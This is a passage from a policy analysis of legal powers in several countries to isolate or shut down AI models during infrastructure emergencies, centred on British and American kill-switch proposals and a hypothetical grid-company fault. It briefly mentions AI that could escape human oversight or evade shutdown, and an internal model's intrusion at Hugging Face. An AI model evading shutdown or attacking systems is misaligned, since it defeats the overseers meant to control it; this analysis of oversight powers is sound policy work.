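The TSA used this power after a ransomware attack in May 2021 led Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel pipeline company, to shut down its pipeline as a precaution. The first directive required pipeline companies to report cyber incidents and name a security coordinator. A second required them to separate their office networks from their control systems, so that each could keep working if attackers compromised the other. The agency later issued similar directives to railways and has renewed them repeatedly.

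Network separation is close to what an operator needs to isolate an AI model. The TSA could plausibly order a pipeline company to disconnect a model from the company's pumps, or to prove in advance that it can. The TSA could not order the model's developer to do anything, and it has no authority over grid companies because electricity is not a form of transport.

### Closing communications networks

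Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the power Americans have most often called an "internet kill switch". Under its text in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the President can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency. The President can close "any facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. The power over wire communication expires no later than six months after that state or threat ends, and Congress can end it sooner. The government must pay the owner just compensation if it takes over a facility instead of closing it.

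Congress wrote the wire provision in 1942, for telephones and telegrams. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, warns that a president could now read it as covering the internet. A 2010 Senate committee report, quoted in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, similarly accepted that the President could shut a network down. The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary of a bill to limit section 706, says that the internet has no single off switch, but that an order to every internet provider could have much the same effect. It also says that no president has used these powers over networks in modern times. President Roosevelt did take control of radio stations in December 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor.

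The radio provision would be difficult to use against AI, because the President can close an electronic device under it only if the device is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles, and a server in a data centre is not. Some lawyers have looked for an AI power there because the provision mentions devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", and nearly all electronic equipment emits them. The wire provision might allow the President to close a data centre's network connections during a war. That would cut off every customer of the data centre, but the model could continue to run inside the building.

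### Foreign models and defence production

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the main law behind American economic sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The government can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and presidents routinely keep emergencies in force for decades.

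IEEPA could reach a model if the developer is foreign. The best precedent is the June 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Commerce Department used rules based on IEEPA to bar the company from supplying its software in the United States. Kaspersky had to stop sales to new customers within a month and updates to existing customers about ten weeks after that. Copies already on American computers kept working, but their protection steadily weakened. A similar ban on a hosted Chinese model would cause a more abrupt disruption, because the grid company would have no copy of its own to keep using.

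IEEPA has two serious limits. It does not let the President regulate the import or export of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked an attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok partly for that reason. A developer could argue that a language model's answers deserve the same exemption. The law is also hard to apply to an American model that an American company uses at home, unless the government can find a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the transaction. Export controls, which the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026, instead restrict who may receive a technology.

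The Defense Production Act of 1950 is meant to increase supply, so it would mostly help the government replace an AI model rather than shut one down. It lets the President require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, which includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, and to fulfil them ahead of other work. In an AI emergency, the government could use it to obtain replacement computing capacity for a hospital that had lost its model. The Act also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, so an administration could try to stop a model by assigning its host's machines to other work, though that would strain the law's purpose. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

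Another part of the Act lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order that required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This use of the Act helps to explain why the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* places the Defense Production Act and IEEPA among the more promising existing powers, and section 706 among the less promising ones. Lawfare, a legal publication, rejects both IEEPA and the Communications Act as a basis for compulsory vetting of new models. The two sources assess the laws for different purposes, and a law can be useful for collecting information about a model, or for banning a foreign one, without giving the President general authority over American developers.

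Courts may also resist attempts to stretch old statutes. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that federal agencies would need new legislation from Congress to control the release of AI models. They rely on the major questions doctrine, under which American courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Their argument concerns a permanent licensing system, and they accept that emergency law might permit restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency. But recent cases suggest that judges do not read statutes more broadly in an emergency. The D.C. Circuit limited section 202(c) to what the court considered its plain meaning, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

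### Australia's power to act on a system itself

Part 3A of Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament added in 2021, is the clearest example of an intervention power in any democracy. It covers sectors including energy, water, health, transport, finance and communications. The government's guide, *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, 2022), describes three measures of increasing force. The Minister for Home Affairs can authorise the head of the department to demand information from a company, order it to act, or ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, to step in.

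All three require an incident that has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that affects or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset. There must be a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister must also be satisfied that no existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

An information direction is the mildest measure. The department could use it to ask the grid company which systems its model can reach and what the model has recently done. This would be useful only if officials already suspected a problem.

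An action direction requires the company to do something or stop doing something. The minister can authorise one only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself and the direction is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. Disobeying a direction can lead to up to two years in prison. The department could use an action direction to make the grid company remove the model's access to the batteries.

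To authorise an intervention, the minister must also conclude that an action direction would not be a practical and effective response, and must obtain the agreement of the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister, as the law firm Lander & Rogers explains. The directorate's staff can then examine the company's computers, install or remove programs, alter data, change how a machine works or disconnect it from a network. At the grid company, they could themselves cut the link between the model and the batteries. They could not do any of this to the developer's servers in California, because the power covers only computers that are part of the Australian asset.

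An authorisation lasts for up to 20 days, but the minister can give a new one if the conditions still hold. The Australian Government's text of the Act requires the minister to exercise these powers personally. The minister must consult the company before authorising an action direction or an intervention, unless the delay would frustrate the response. Afterwards, the department must send a written report to Parliament's intelligence committee. According to Lander & Rogers, companies cannot use the ordinary statute for challenging government decisions, but the courts keep their constitutional power to stop officials from acting unlawfully.

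There is no public record of the directorate intervening under Part 3A. Before Parliament passed the power, large technology companies opposed it, arguing that officials who did not know their networks could make an incident worse. That objection is especially strong in a control room. The requirement that an intervention be technically feasible offers some protection, but it does not guarantee that the people carrying it out understand the plant.

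The original Part 3A covered only cyber security incidents, which the Act defines as involving unauthorised access, modification or impairment. A model that malfunctioned while doing its authorised job would have been hard to fit within that definition. In November 2024 Parliament passed an amending Act (Australian Government, 2024), and information and action directions can now deal with serious incidents of any kind, including floods, physical attacks and technical failures, and with their knock-on effects. The directorate can still intervene only in cyber security incidents. If the grid company's model failed without any attack, the department could therefore order the company to disconnect it, but could not send the directorate to do so.

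Australia has a separate power for risks that have not yet caused an incident. Under section 32 of the Act, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, the minister can direct an operator to do or not do something if there is a risk of an act or omission that would be "prejudicial to security". The minister must first obtain an adverse assessment from the domestic intelligence agency and try to negotiate. This is the closest Australian equivalent of Britain's vendor-related direction, and the government would naturally use it if it distrusted a model's developer.

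### The European Union's power over models

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the European Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. "Systemic risk" means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU, including through accidents or loss of control. Although these are formally requests, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

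Restriction could mean keeping a model from some customers or uses. Withdrawal stops further supply. The Act defines recall for AI systems, not models, and the definition includes taking a product out of service or disabling its use. A recall of the grid company's hosted model would probably require the developer to stop serving it in the EU, though the developer could still offer it elsewhere. The power extends to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe. The Act normally requires them to appoint a representative there, to whom the Commission can send its demand.

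The European Commission's power to order a model off the market under Article 93 of the EU AI Act would be slow to use in an emergency. The Commission can demand documents, then test the model through an interface or by inspecting its code, and may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting any measure. Article 93 requires only that a measure be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could move faster if the evidence were already clear. But the Act sets no timetable for emergencies, such as a model threatening the electricity supply that night, and the penalty for refusing is a fine that the Commission imposes afterwards. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the Commission had ordered any model off the market.

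The Act also exempts research and testing on unreleased models. If an internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion attacked a European grid, its developer could argue that Article 93 did not apply.

National authorities have separate powers over AI systems, which are particular products or installations that may contain a general-purpose model. If an authority finds that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaches the Act, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Human supervisors must be able to stop a high-risk system safely, through a stop button or a similar procedure. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for these infrastructure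 systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

The grid company's model may not count as high-risk. The Act's preamble describes a safety component as something that protects infrastructure but isn't needed for it to function, such as a water pressure monitor. A model that decides when batteries discharge is closer to the ordinary running of the grid. The strictest rules could therefore apply to an AI alarm but not to the model that controls the batteries.

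Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cyber security law for essential services, national authorities can give binding instructions to energy companies, hospitals, banks, water companies and other operators. These can include measures to prevent or remedy an incident, with a deadline. If an essential organisation still fails to act, the authority can suspend a certification or authorisation for some of its services, or seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managerial duties. The directive covers cloud companies and data centres, so an authority could also instruct the company hosting a model, but it does not list AI developers as a category. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law and many missed the deadline, so the exact procedure depends on where the grid company operates.

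A European government could use the two laws together, ordering the grid company to isolate the model within hours under its NIS2 rules while the Commission investigated whether the developer should withdraw it from all users. The developer's own reports would help. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. That deadline is short by regulatory standards but much longer than the seconds in which a grid can fail.

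### Canada's bill

Canada's main proposal is Bill C-8, which the government introduced in June 2025 after an earlier version lapsed that January. It had not become law by the end of 2025. As introduced, the bill would create a Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act covering banks, telecoms companies, nuclear facilities, federally regulated transport, and pipelines and power lines that cross provincial or national borders. The federal cabinet could order an operator to take any measure needed to protect a critical cyber system, and could keep the order secret. Such an order might require a Canadian grid company to disconnect an AI model, but only if the company's lines crossed a provincial or national border, because the provinces regulate most electricity.

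The bill would also amend the Telecommunications Act. Cabinet could ban telecoms companies from using a named supplier's products, as Britain did with Huawei. To secure the telecoms system, the industry minister could order them to stop serving a specified person. The minister might be able to use this power to cut off a host or developer from Canadian networks. That would be a blunt form of isolation, and the model itself would keep running.

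### China's emergency rules

China has gone further than most countries in planning for AI emergencies, though much of this planning is guidance. In February 2025 its national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI providers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describe what a provider should do before, during and after each one. Zhang and colleagues add that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and conventional security, and that measures to prepare for an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped.

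China's power to stop a service comes from older and firmer rules. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of influential public services to register with the government and pass a security assessment. If a provider refuses to correct a breach, or the breach is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. The internet regulator can have others take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks Chinese law, which in practice means blocking it. The Cybersecurity Law also allows the authorities to restrict communications in a particular area during a major public security incident, if the State Council (China's cabinet) approves.

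The Interim Measures cover services for the public, so a model that a grid company runs for its own engineers may fall outside them. This probably matters less in China than elsewhere, because the state owns the large grid companies and can instruct their managers without a special statute. Chinese developers can also disable a feature quickly across the whole country. In June 2025, several switched off image recognition in their chatbots during the national university entrance exam hours to prevent cheating, without any published government order.

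### The powers compared

The last column of the table gives the most that each power could plausibly reach. Canada's entry describes the bill as introduced.

| Power | Who receives the order | Trigger | Time limit | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 202(c) | Grid operators, power companies and some large customers | War or an electricity emergency | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law | Operator's equipment only |
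| US, section 215A | Owners, users and operators of critical parts of the grid | Grid security emergency identified by the President | 15 days, renewable | Operator, possibly a host |
| US, transport security directives | Pipelines, railways and airlines | Urgent threat to transport security | 90 days unless a board ratifies the directive | Operator only |
| US, section 706 (wires) | Owners of communications facilities | War or threat of war | Six months after the war or threat ends | Network links, not the model |
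| US, IEEPA | People and companies under US jurisdiction | National emergency with a largely foreign source | One year, renewable | A foreign model |
| US, Defense Production Act | Companies in the United States | Needs of national defence | None for each order, but Congress must renew the Act | Neither model nor operator, except by a strained reading |
| Australia, action direction | Companies responsible for the asset | Serious incident of any kind | 20 days, renewable | Operator, or a host in Australia |
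| Australia, intervention | The Australian Signals Directorate, at the government's request | Serious cyber incident that a direction would not resolve | 20 days, renewable | The asset's own computers |
| EU, AI Act (models) | Developer | Commission finds the measure necessary and appropriate | None | The model, across the EU |
| EU, AI Act (systems) | Supplier or user of the system | Risk to health, safety or rights, with a breach of the Act | None, but the company must act within 15 working days | One AI system |
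| EU, NIS2 | Operators, cloud companies and data centres | Security failings or an incident | Set by the national authority | Operator or host |
| Canada, Bill C-8 | Federally regulated operators | Need to protect a critical cyber system | None fixed | Operator only |
| China, Interim Measures | Providers of public AI services | Serious or uncorrected breach | None fixed | A hosted model |

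## What would the British shutdown proposals add?

In 2026, members of both Houses of Parliament tried to add an AI shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed one in the Commons as new clause 12, and Lord Clement-Jones proposed a tougher version in the Lords. The government rejected the idea in September, and no British shutdown power had become law by 5 December.

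Both versions would have let a minister act on the model itself or on the building where it runs, whereas orders under Part 4 of the Bill mostly go to the organisations that use the model. The proposals would also have required data centres to prepare for a shutdown, which Part 4 does not expressly require.

### What new clause 12 would have allowed

*Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) gives the text and lists 11 supporters: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru (the Welsh nationalist party) and one independent. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the amendment.

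The clause would have let ministers create a shutdown power through regulations, but would not have created one itself. It provided that regulations made under clause 29, the Bill's general power to set security rules for essential services, "may confer" what it called last-resort powers on the Secretary of State. A minister who disliked the idea could have chosen not to make those regulations. A willing minister would have needed time to draft them, so if the clause had passed in June, the government would probably still have had no power to use under it in July.

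With regulations in place, the Secretary of State could have ordered the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system "used or deployed" by one. An AI system meets that description if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to organisations that provide essential services. The grid company's hosted model would qualify. The clause does not specify who must receive the order, but its other duties apply to data centre operators, so they are the most likely recipients.

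The definition of "AI system" is very broad, covering any machine-based system that can infer from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs. The grid company's old forecasting program, its fallback, may well fit. That would not matter if the program ran on the company's own computers. But if the company rented space for it in the same data centre as the model, closing the building would shut down both the model and its fallback.

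Shutdown is the only measure the clause names for the minister's order, so it is unclear whether a minister could use the order to slow a model, restrict its users or cut its connections. The text also does not require the order to be necessary and proportionate, although clause 43 and the vendor-related directions both have that requirement. A court would probably expect some proportionality anyway, because human rights law protects property, but it is odd that the most drastic of the three powers has the least restraint on the initial decision.

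### The test for an emergency

A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that at least one of the computer systems the Bill protects had suffered a "security or operational compromise", that the use or operation of an AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. The risk qualifies if there is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, of significant damage to the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or of severe, large-scale harm to human life. A probable regional blackout would be enough, even if nobody expected deaths.

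Unlike clause 43, this test would not require the minister to show a risk to national security, so an accidental fault that threatened a blackout would be enough. But it is harder to meet in another way, because new clause 12 requires a compromise that already exists, while clause 43 covers the threat of one and a vendor-related direction needs only a risk that could arise. If a minister learned that a model could break into the grid but had not yet done so, the minister would have to wait or use another power.

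The clause covers less than its supporters claimed. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said the clause would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, Computer Weekly reported. But a model still in development is not normally available to the public or to essential services, so it would not count as "used or deployed". There would also be no emergency until a protected system had been compromised. An internal research model like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion would fall outside the clause, even if it ran in London and attacked a British hospital.

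### Drills, secure lines and officials at the switch

The regulations would have had to require operators of data centres that train or run AI to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, give the Secretary of State a secure way to reach them, and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening.

These duties are the best part of the proposal. A data centre can hold many customers' machines, and its staff may not know which machines run a particular model. They could find out during an exercise rather than an emergency. A secure line would also help staff tell a real order to switch off a building from a forged one.

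Breaking these rules would be a criminal offence. The regulations could also let the Secretary of State, or someone the minister designated, intervene if they reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence, was committing it or might be about to. Officials could then close premises, turn systems off or take any other action necessary to control the risk. This intervention power resembles Australia's but does not require the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister to agree.

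The clause does not expressly make it an offence to ignore a shutdown order. The offence it creates is breaking the rules on preparation, and officials' power to step in depends on that offence. A data centre's operator could install every required device, complete every exercise and still refuse to shut down, then argue that officials had no right to shut the centre down themselves. Ministers could probably close this gap by adding a duty to obey shutdown orders to the regulations, because the clause's list of duties is open-ended.

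### What Parliament and the courts could do afterwards

New clause 12 would require the Secretary of State, within seven days of giving an order, to lay a report before Parliament with the order and the reasons for it, and to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. It makes no exception for national security. This reporting requirement is stricter than clause 43, which lets ministers keep a direction from Parliament altogether. But new clause 12 does not require Parliament to approve the shutdown, and it sets no date for the shutdown to end.

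If officials intervened, they would have to give the operator written notice with reasons and explain its right to apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. The text requires notice "of the action taken" as soon as reasonably practicable, although Computer Weekly described the notice as a warning ahead of a shutdown. The machines would therefore usually have stopped before a judge heard the case.

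The right to go to court arises only when officials step in. A data centre that resisted the minister's order until officials arrived could therefore ask for compensation. If it obeyed at once, it would have only judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging government decisions, in which judges rarely award damages. The grid company might lose its model either way, but it has no stated right to be heard or compensated.

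Ministers would also have to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency, including hostile states, autonomous cyber-attacks and AI that could escape human oversight.

### The Commons debate

In a debate on 2 June, Sobel named climate and nature, and AI and data centres, as two types of national emergency that call for agility and long-term planning (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). When the Bill came back to the Commons on 16 June, he described data centres as the warehouse-like buildings on which almost all digital activity relies. He pointed out that most of Britain's are in Greater London, and argued that having them in the country allows the government to regulate them, according to UK Parliament's record. New clause 12 depends on the same reasoning, since a minister can most easily switch off machines in Britain.

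While Sobel worried that Britain could not turn off a service that had become dangerous, the other MPs who mentioned kill switches that day were mostly worried that someone abroad could turn off a service Britain needed. The chair of Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy cited Norway and Denmark's discovery of kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, pointed to the US government's decision that month to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

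MPs never voted on new clause 12. The government won all three votes on amendments that day, according to UK Parliament. MPs rejected a digital sovereignty strategy by 255 votes to 77, a register of hostile foreign powers by 258 to 151, and a limit on sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial by 246 to 162. The Bill then passed its third reading without a vote and went to the Lords with no shutdown clause.

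### Lord Clement-Jones's version

Clement-Jones revived the clause for the Lords committee, and Baroness Kidron (independent) and Baroness Harding of Winscombe (Conservative) co-signed it. The text in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 26 August, follows Sobel's closely but goes further in several places.

It adds "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys an AI system on a substantial scale. They would have the same duties as data centres to install equipment, keep a secure line open and hold exercises. This is an improvement because the developer of a hosted model can often stop the model more precisely than the host can, and Sobel's version placed no duties on developers unless they ran their own data centres.

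The Lords version also partly covers unreleased models. An emergency could arise from any AI system "operating from data centres", whether or not the public could use it, so the minister could declare one if an internal model in London attacked a British hospital. But the power to shut down a particular AI system would cover only those deployed on a substantial scale, and the minister would have to close the whole data centre to stop a single experiment.

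The proposals would make penalties heavier and more specific, with up to two years in prison for a data centre operator or AI provider that broke the rules on preparation. Adding these penalties disrupted the clause's numbering. As tabled, the main legal safeguard, a duty to give notice and explain the right to go to court, mistakenly referred to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on closing premises. Peers could have corrected this easily.

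LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) reported Clement-Jones's argument that the government "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". Ministers could probably already order a shutdown through emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, but they would have to write those regulations during the crisis, and data centres would have had no reason to prepare for them.

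He was less willing to trust ministers with regulations in general. Another of his amendments would have required ministers to hold a public consultation of at least eight weeks before making rules under several parts of the Bill, apparently including clause 29, unless the matter was urgent. If both amendments had passed, ministers would normally have had to consult the data centre industry before writing the shutdown rules. That would have answered some of the objections to leaving so much of the power to regulations.

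The committee met on 1 and 3 September. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), published on 4 September, shows that the committee had by then reached clause 37, past the place where the shutdown clause would have gone. Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, and an amendment passes there only if nobody objects, so a clause that the government opposed could not pass at that stage.

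### Why the government refused

The Cabinet Office rejected the proposal on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson said companies were responsible for safety, and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute (the government's AI testing body) and the Bill's other protections for essential services and data centres.

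The refusal came just after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. LBC reported that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had acknowledged risks to national security and had given Kanishka Narayan, the AI safety minister, a seat at the Cabinet table. Officials added that the government was considering whether it needed further targeted and proportionate measures.

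The argument about models abroad is strong for some emergencies and weak for others. If criminals were using a model hosted overseas to attack the grid, cutting off British customers would not slow the attackers, and could deprive British defenders of a tool they were using to find the intrusion. Cutting off British customers would also not help if the government feared that someone might misuse a model, because that person could be in any country.

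But if the grid company's own model is discharging batteries at the wrong time, the purpose of stopping it is to protect the British grid, so it doesn't matter whether people in other countries can still use it. Ministers accepted this reasoning when they removed Huawei equipment from 5G networks, although Huawei could still sell it elsewhere. The government's own vendor-related directions would also be limited to Britain.

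The spokesperson also said that Britain cannot turn AI off, but neither version of the clause would have turned off AI in general. The government could have made a stronger case by arguing that the clause lacked a proportionality test, offered no measure milder than shutdown and did nothing to protect the other services in a closed data centre.

Miotti's main argument was that the UK "is not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot shut down a threat on its own soil. This is persuasive for a model running in a British data centre, but much less so for one running in Virginia, where a British minister would need the company's cooperation or the American government's help to shut it down.

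Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, supported emergency powers but told ITPro that they solved only half the problem. He argued that Britain's reliance on foreign suppliers already gives foreign governments and companies an effective kill switch over its infrastructure. Civo sells a domestic alternative, so Boost has a commercial interest in this argument, but it fairly describes the grid company's position, because an American developer can cut off the company's model regardless of British law.

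A British minister may also know very little about the model. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations and had withheld it from Britain's testing institute. A minister deciding within hours whether a model poses a catastrophic risk would naturally ask the institute, but its advice would be much weaker if its staff had never used the model.

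### Proposals to act before an emergency

Peers also proposed ways to stop a dangerous model before it had compromised anything. One of Clement-Jones's amendments would have let the AI Security Institute set safety standards for the most capable AI systems, inspect them, and make a provider suspend or restrict one that failed. The institute could have acted without waiting for an attack or a fault if a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential services.

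This proposal would cover the emergency that new clause 12 misses, in which a model works properly but is dangerous if misused. Its first use would probably be slow, because the government would have to define which systems count as "frontier", the institute would have to publish standards, and further regulations would have to set out how companies could respond and appeal. The proposal would also turn the institute from a research organisation into a regulator.

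Kidron's "red lines" amendment, which Clement-Jones and Harding co-signed, was much more ambitious. It would have required proof that AI services covered by the Bill's rules for digital services could not do certain things, such as evade shutdown or carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure without human direction. The institute would have had to approve each service before its release in the UK. Testers can rarely prove that a model lacks a capability. After the Hugging Face incident, it is hard to see how the developers of the leading models could have passed this test, so the amendment might have kept those models off the British market.

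Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems used*, that Sobel planned a separate AI Security Bill. Bills from backbench MPs seldom pass unless the government gives them parliamentary time, and there was no report by 5 December that this one had become law.

### The government's October amendment

The amendment the government tabled on 19 October adopted only the investigative part of these proposals. It contains no reported power to stop a model.

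MPs and peers had already suggested more specific ways to learn from AI incidents. A Commons amendment in June would have given the national cyber incident team 72 hours to send the AI Security Institute technical details of incidents involving machine learning. Harding proposed in the Lords that regulated organisations must report near misses within 72 hours. A report of a near miss at one grid company could warn others using the same model, and a fixed deadline would make the warning more likely to arrive in time.

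The October package also limits the sharing of information under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), Telecompaper reported. This partly addresses the concern about unfair trials behind a proposal that MPs voted down in June. It also still allows Britain to share information with the US government, which would matter in an emergency involving an American developer.

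There is no report that peers added a shutdown power at report stage or afterwards.

### The three British powers side by side

The table compares Sobel's clause with the two powers in Part 4, as the government proposed to amend them.

| | Clause 43 direction | Vendor-related direction | New clause 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person ordered | Regulated organisations, including large data centres, and others named in regulations | Organisations named in regulations | Probably the data centre operator (the Lords version adds AI providers) |
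| Trigger | A compromise, or the threat of one, that puts national security at risk | A national security risk from using a supplier's product or service | An existing compromise, to which AI contributed, that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Speed | Immediate for organisations already regulated | Immediate once regulations cover the organisation | Immediate once ministers have made the regulations, with no duty to consult before an order |
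| Advance preparation | None specific to a shutdown | Possible referral of contracts before signing | Shutdown equipment, a secure line and regular exercises |
| Enforcement | Inspections and large fines | A legal duty to comply | Criminal penalties, and officials can turn systems off |
| Remedies | Judicial review | Consultation beforehand where practicable, and judicial review | High Court relief, including compensation, if officials step in |

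### One evening at the grid company

Suppose the developer updates the hosted model, and the new version misreads demand. At five o'clock on a January evening, it starts discharging the grid company's batteries, which will leave them empty at the evening peak. Forty operators use the same model for similar work. The grid company's engineers notice the problem and remove the battery tool themselves, but several other operators have not noticed, and the national control room expects a regional blackout at seven.

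Under clause 43, a minister who judged that the blackout would put national security at risk could order each operator to disconnect the model from its batteries. This is the most precise of the available orders, but officials would have to send it to every operator that had not already acted and confirm that each had complied. The threat of a fine next year would do little to make operators act faster.

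A vendor-related direction would be more useful in the following weeks than on the evening itself. If no regulations yet covered the operators, officials would have to use the urgent procedure before they could issue one. Once the batteries were safe, the minister could bar operators from reconnecting the model until the developer had shown what went wrong.

New clause 12 would be the fastest if ministers had already made the regulations and the model ran in a British data centre. The minister would not need to consider national security. The batteries' behaviour is an operational compromise, an AI system has caused it, and large-scale disruption is reasonably likely. One order to the data centre would stop the model for all forty operators, and staff who had rehearsed the shutdown might complete it in minutes.

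That order would also cut off every customer the model was serving properly from the building, and force all forty operators onto their fallbacks shortly before the busiest hour of the day. The best response would be for the developer to restore the previous version of the model. The Lords proposal would at least put the developer on the secure line, but neither proposal expressly lets the minister order that repair instead of a shutdown. If the model ran in Ireland or the United States, officials would probably have to contact the operators one by one again.

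### What is new, and what ministers could already do

Much of the shutdown power duplicates other law. A minister could use clause 43 to make a large data centre, and perhaps a developer, disable a system if a compromise of the centre's or developer's own systems threatened national security. Ministers already have the Civil Contingencies Act for other severe emergencies, including accidents.

New clause 12 would add a standing power to deal with serious accidents that do not threaten national security. It would also let officials step in and turn off a system without emergency regulations. The accident power would be useful for faults that spread across many operators. The power to step in is harder to justify, because data centre staff would nearly always be better at stopping their own machines, and no British data centre is known to have refused an emergency request to do so.

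The preparation duties are also new, but ministers may not need new clause 12 to impose them. Clause 29, to which Sobel attached his proposal, already allows regulations on the security and resilience of the systems behind essential services. The government could try to use it to make large AI data centres record which machines run which models, keep a secure line open and rehearse a shutdown. A minister could then order a shutdown under clause 43.

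## What would the American shutdown proposals add?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to slow, restrict or shut down its model after certain serious incidents. No existing federal law clearly gives an official that power over an American model used in the United States. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and no vote on it had been reported by 5 December.

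Two other bills would leave the decision to companies. The AI Emergency Button Act would make developers build a way to stop their models, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations find and stop AI agents on their own networks.

### Which companies and models the Kill Switch Act covers

A model counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The company must operate the model or a system built on it, offer it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. The U.S. House text exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

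The grid company does not meet these tests because it uses the hosted model without offering it to anyone else. The developer would probably qualify, and a cloud company that sells access to the model might too, if it earns enough from those sales.

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, which could delay its application to new models. If it applies to each model separately, a model released in March has no revenue from the year before, and its developer might not have to comply until the following January. Counting all of a developer's large models together would avoid this, but the wording can be read either way.

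The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The $100 million figure would need revisiting because the same sum buys more training each year as computing gets cheaper. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, would also decide which incidents count. The copy of the bill that Lieu's office posted sets the list of incidents itself and does not expressly give CISA that role.

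### What developers would have to be able to do

The Secretary would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the model down. Suspending a pattern of use is probably the most valuable of these for infrastructure, because the developer could, for example, block requests to discharge batteries while the model kept answering all other requests.

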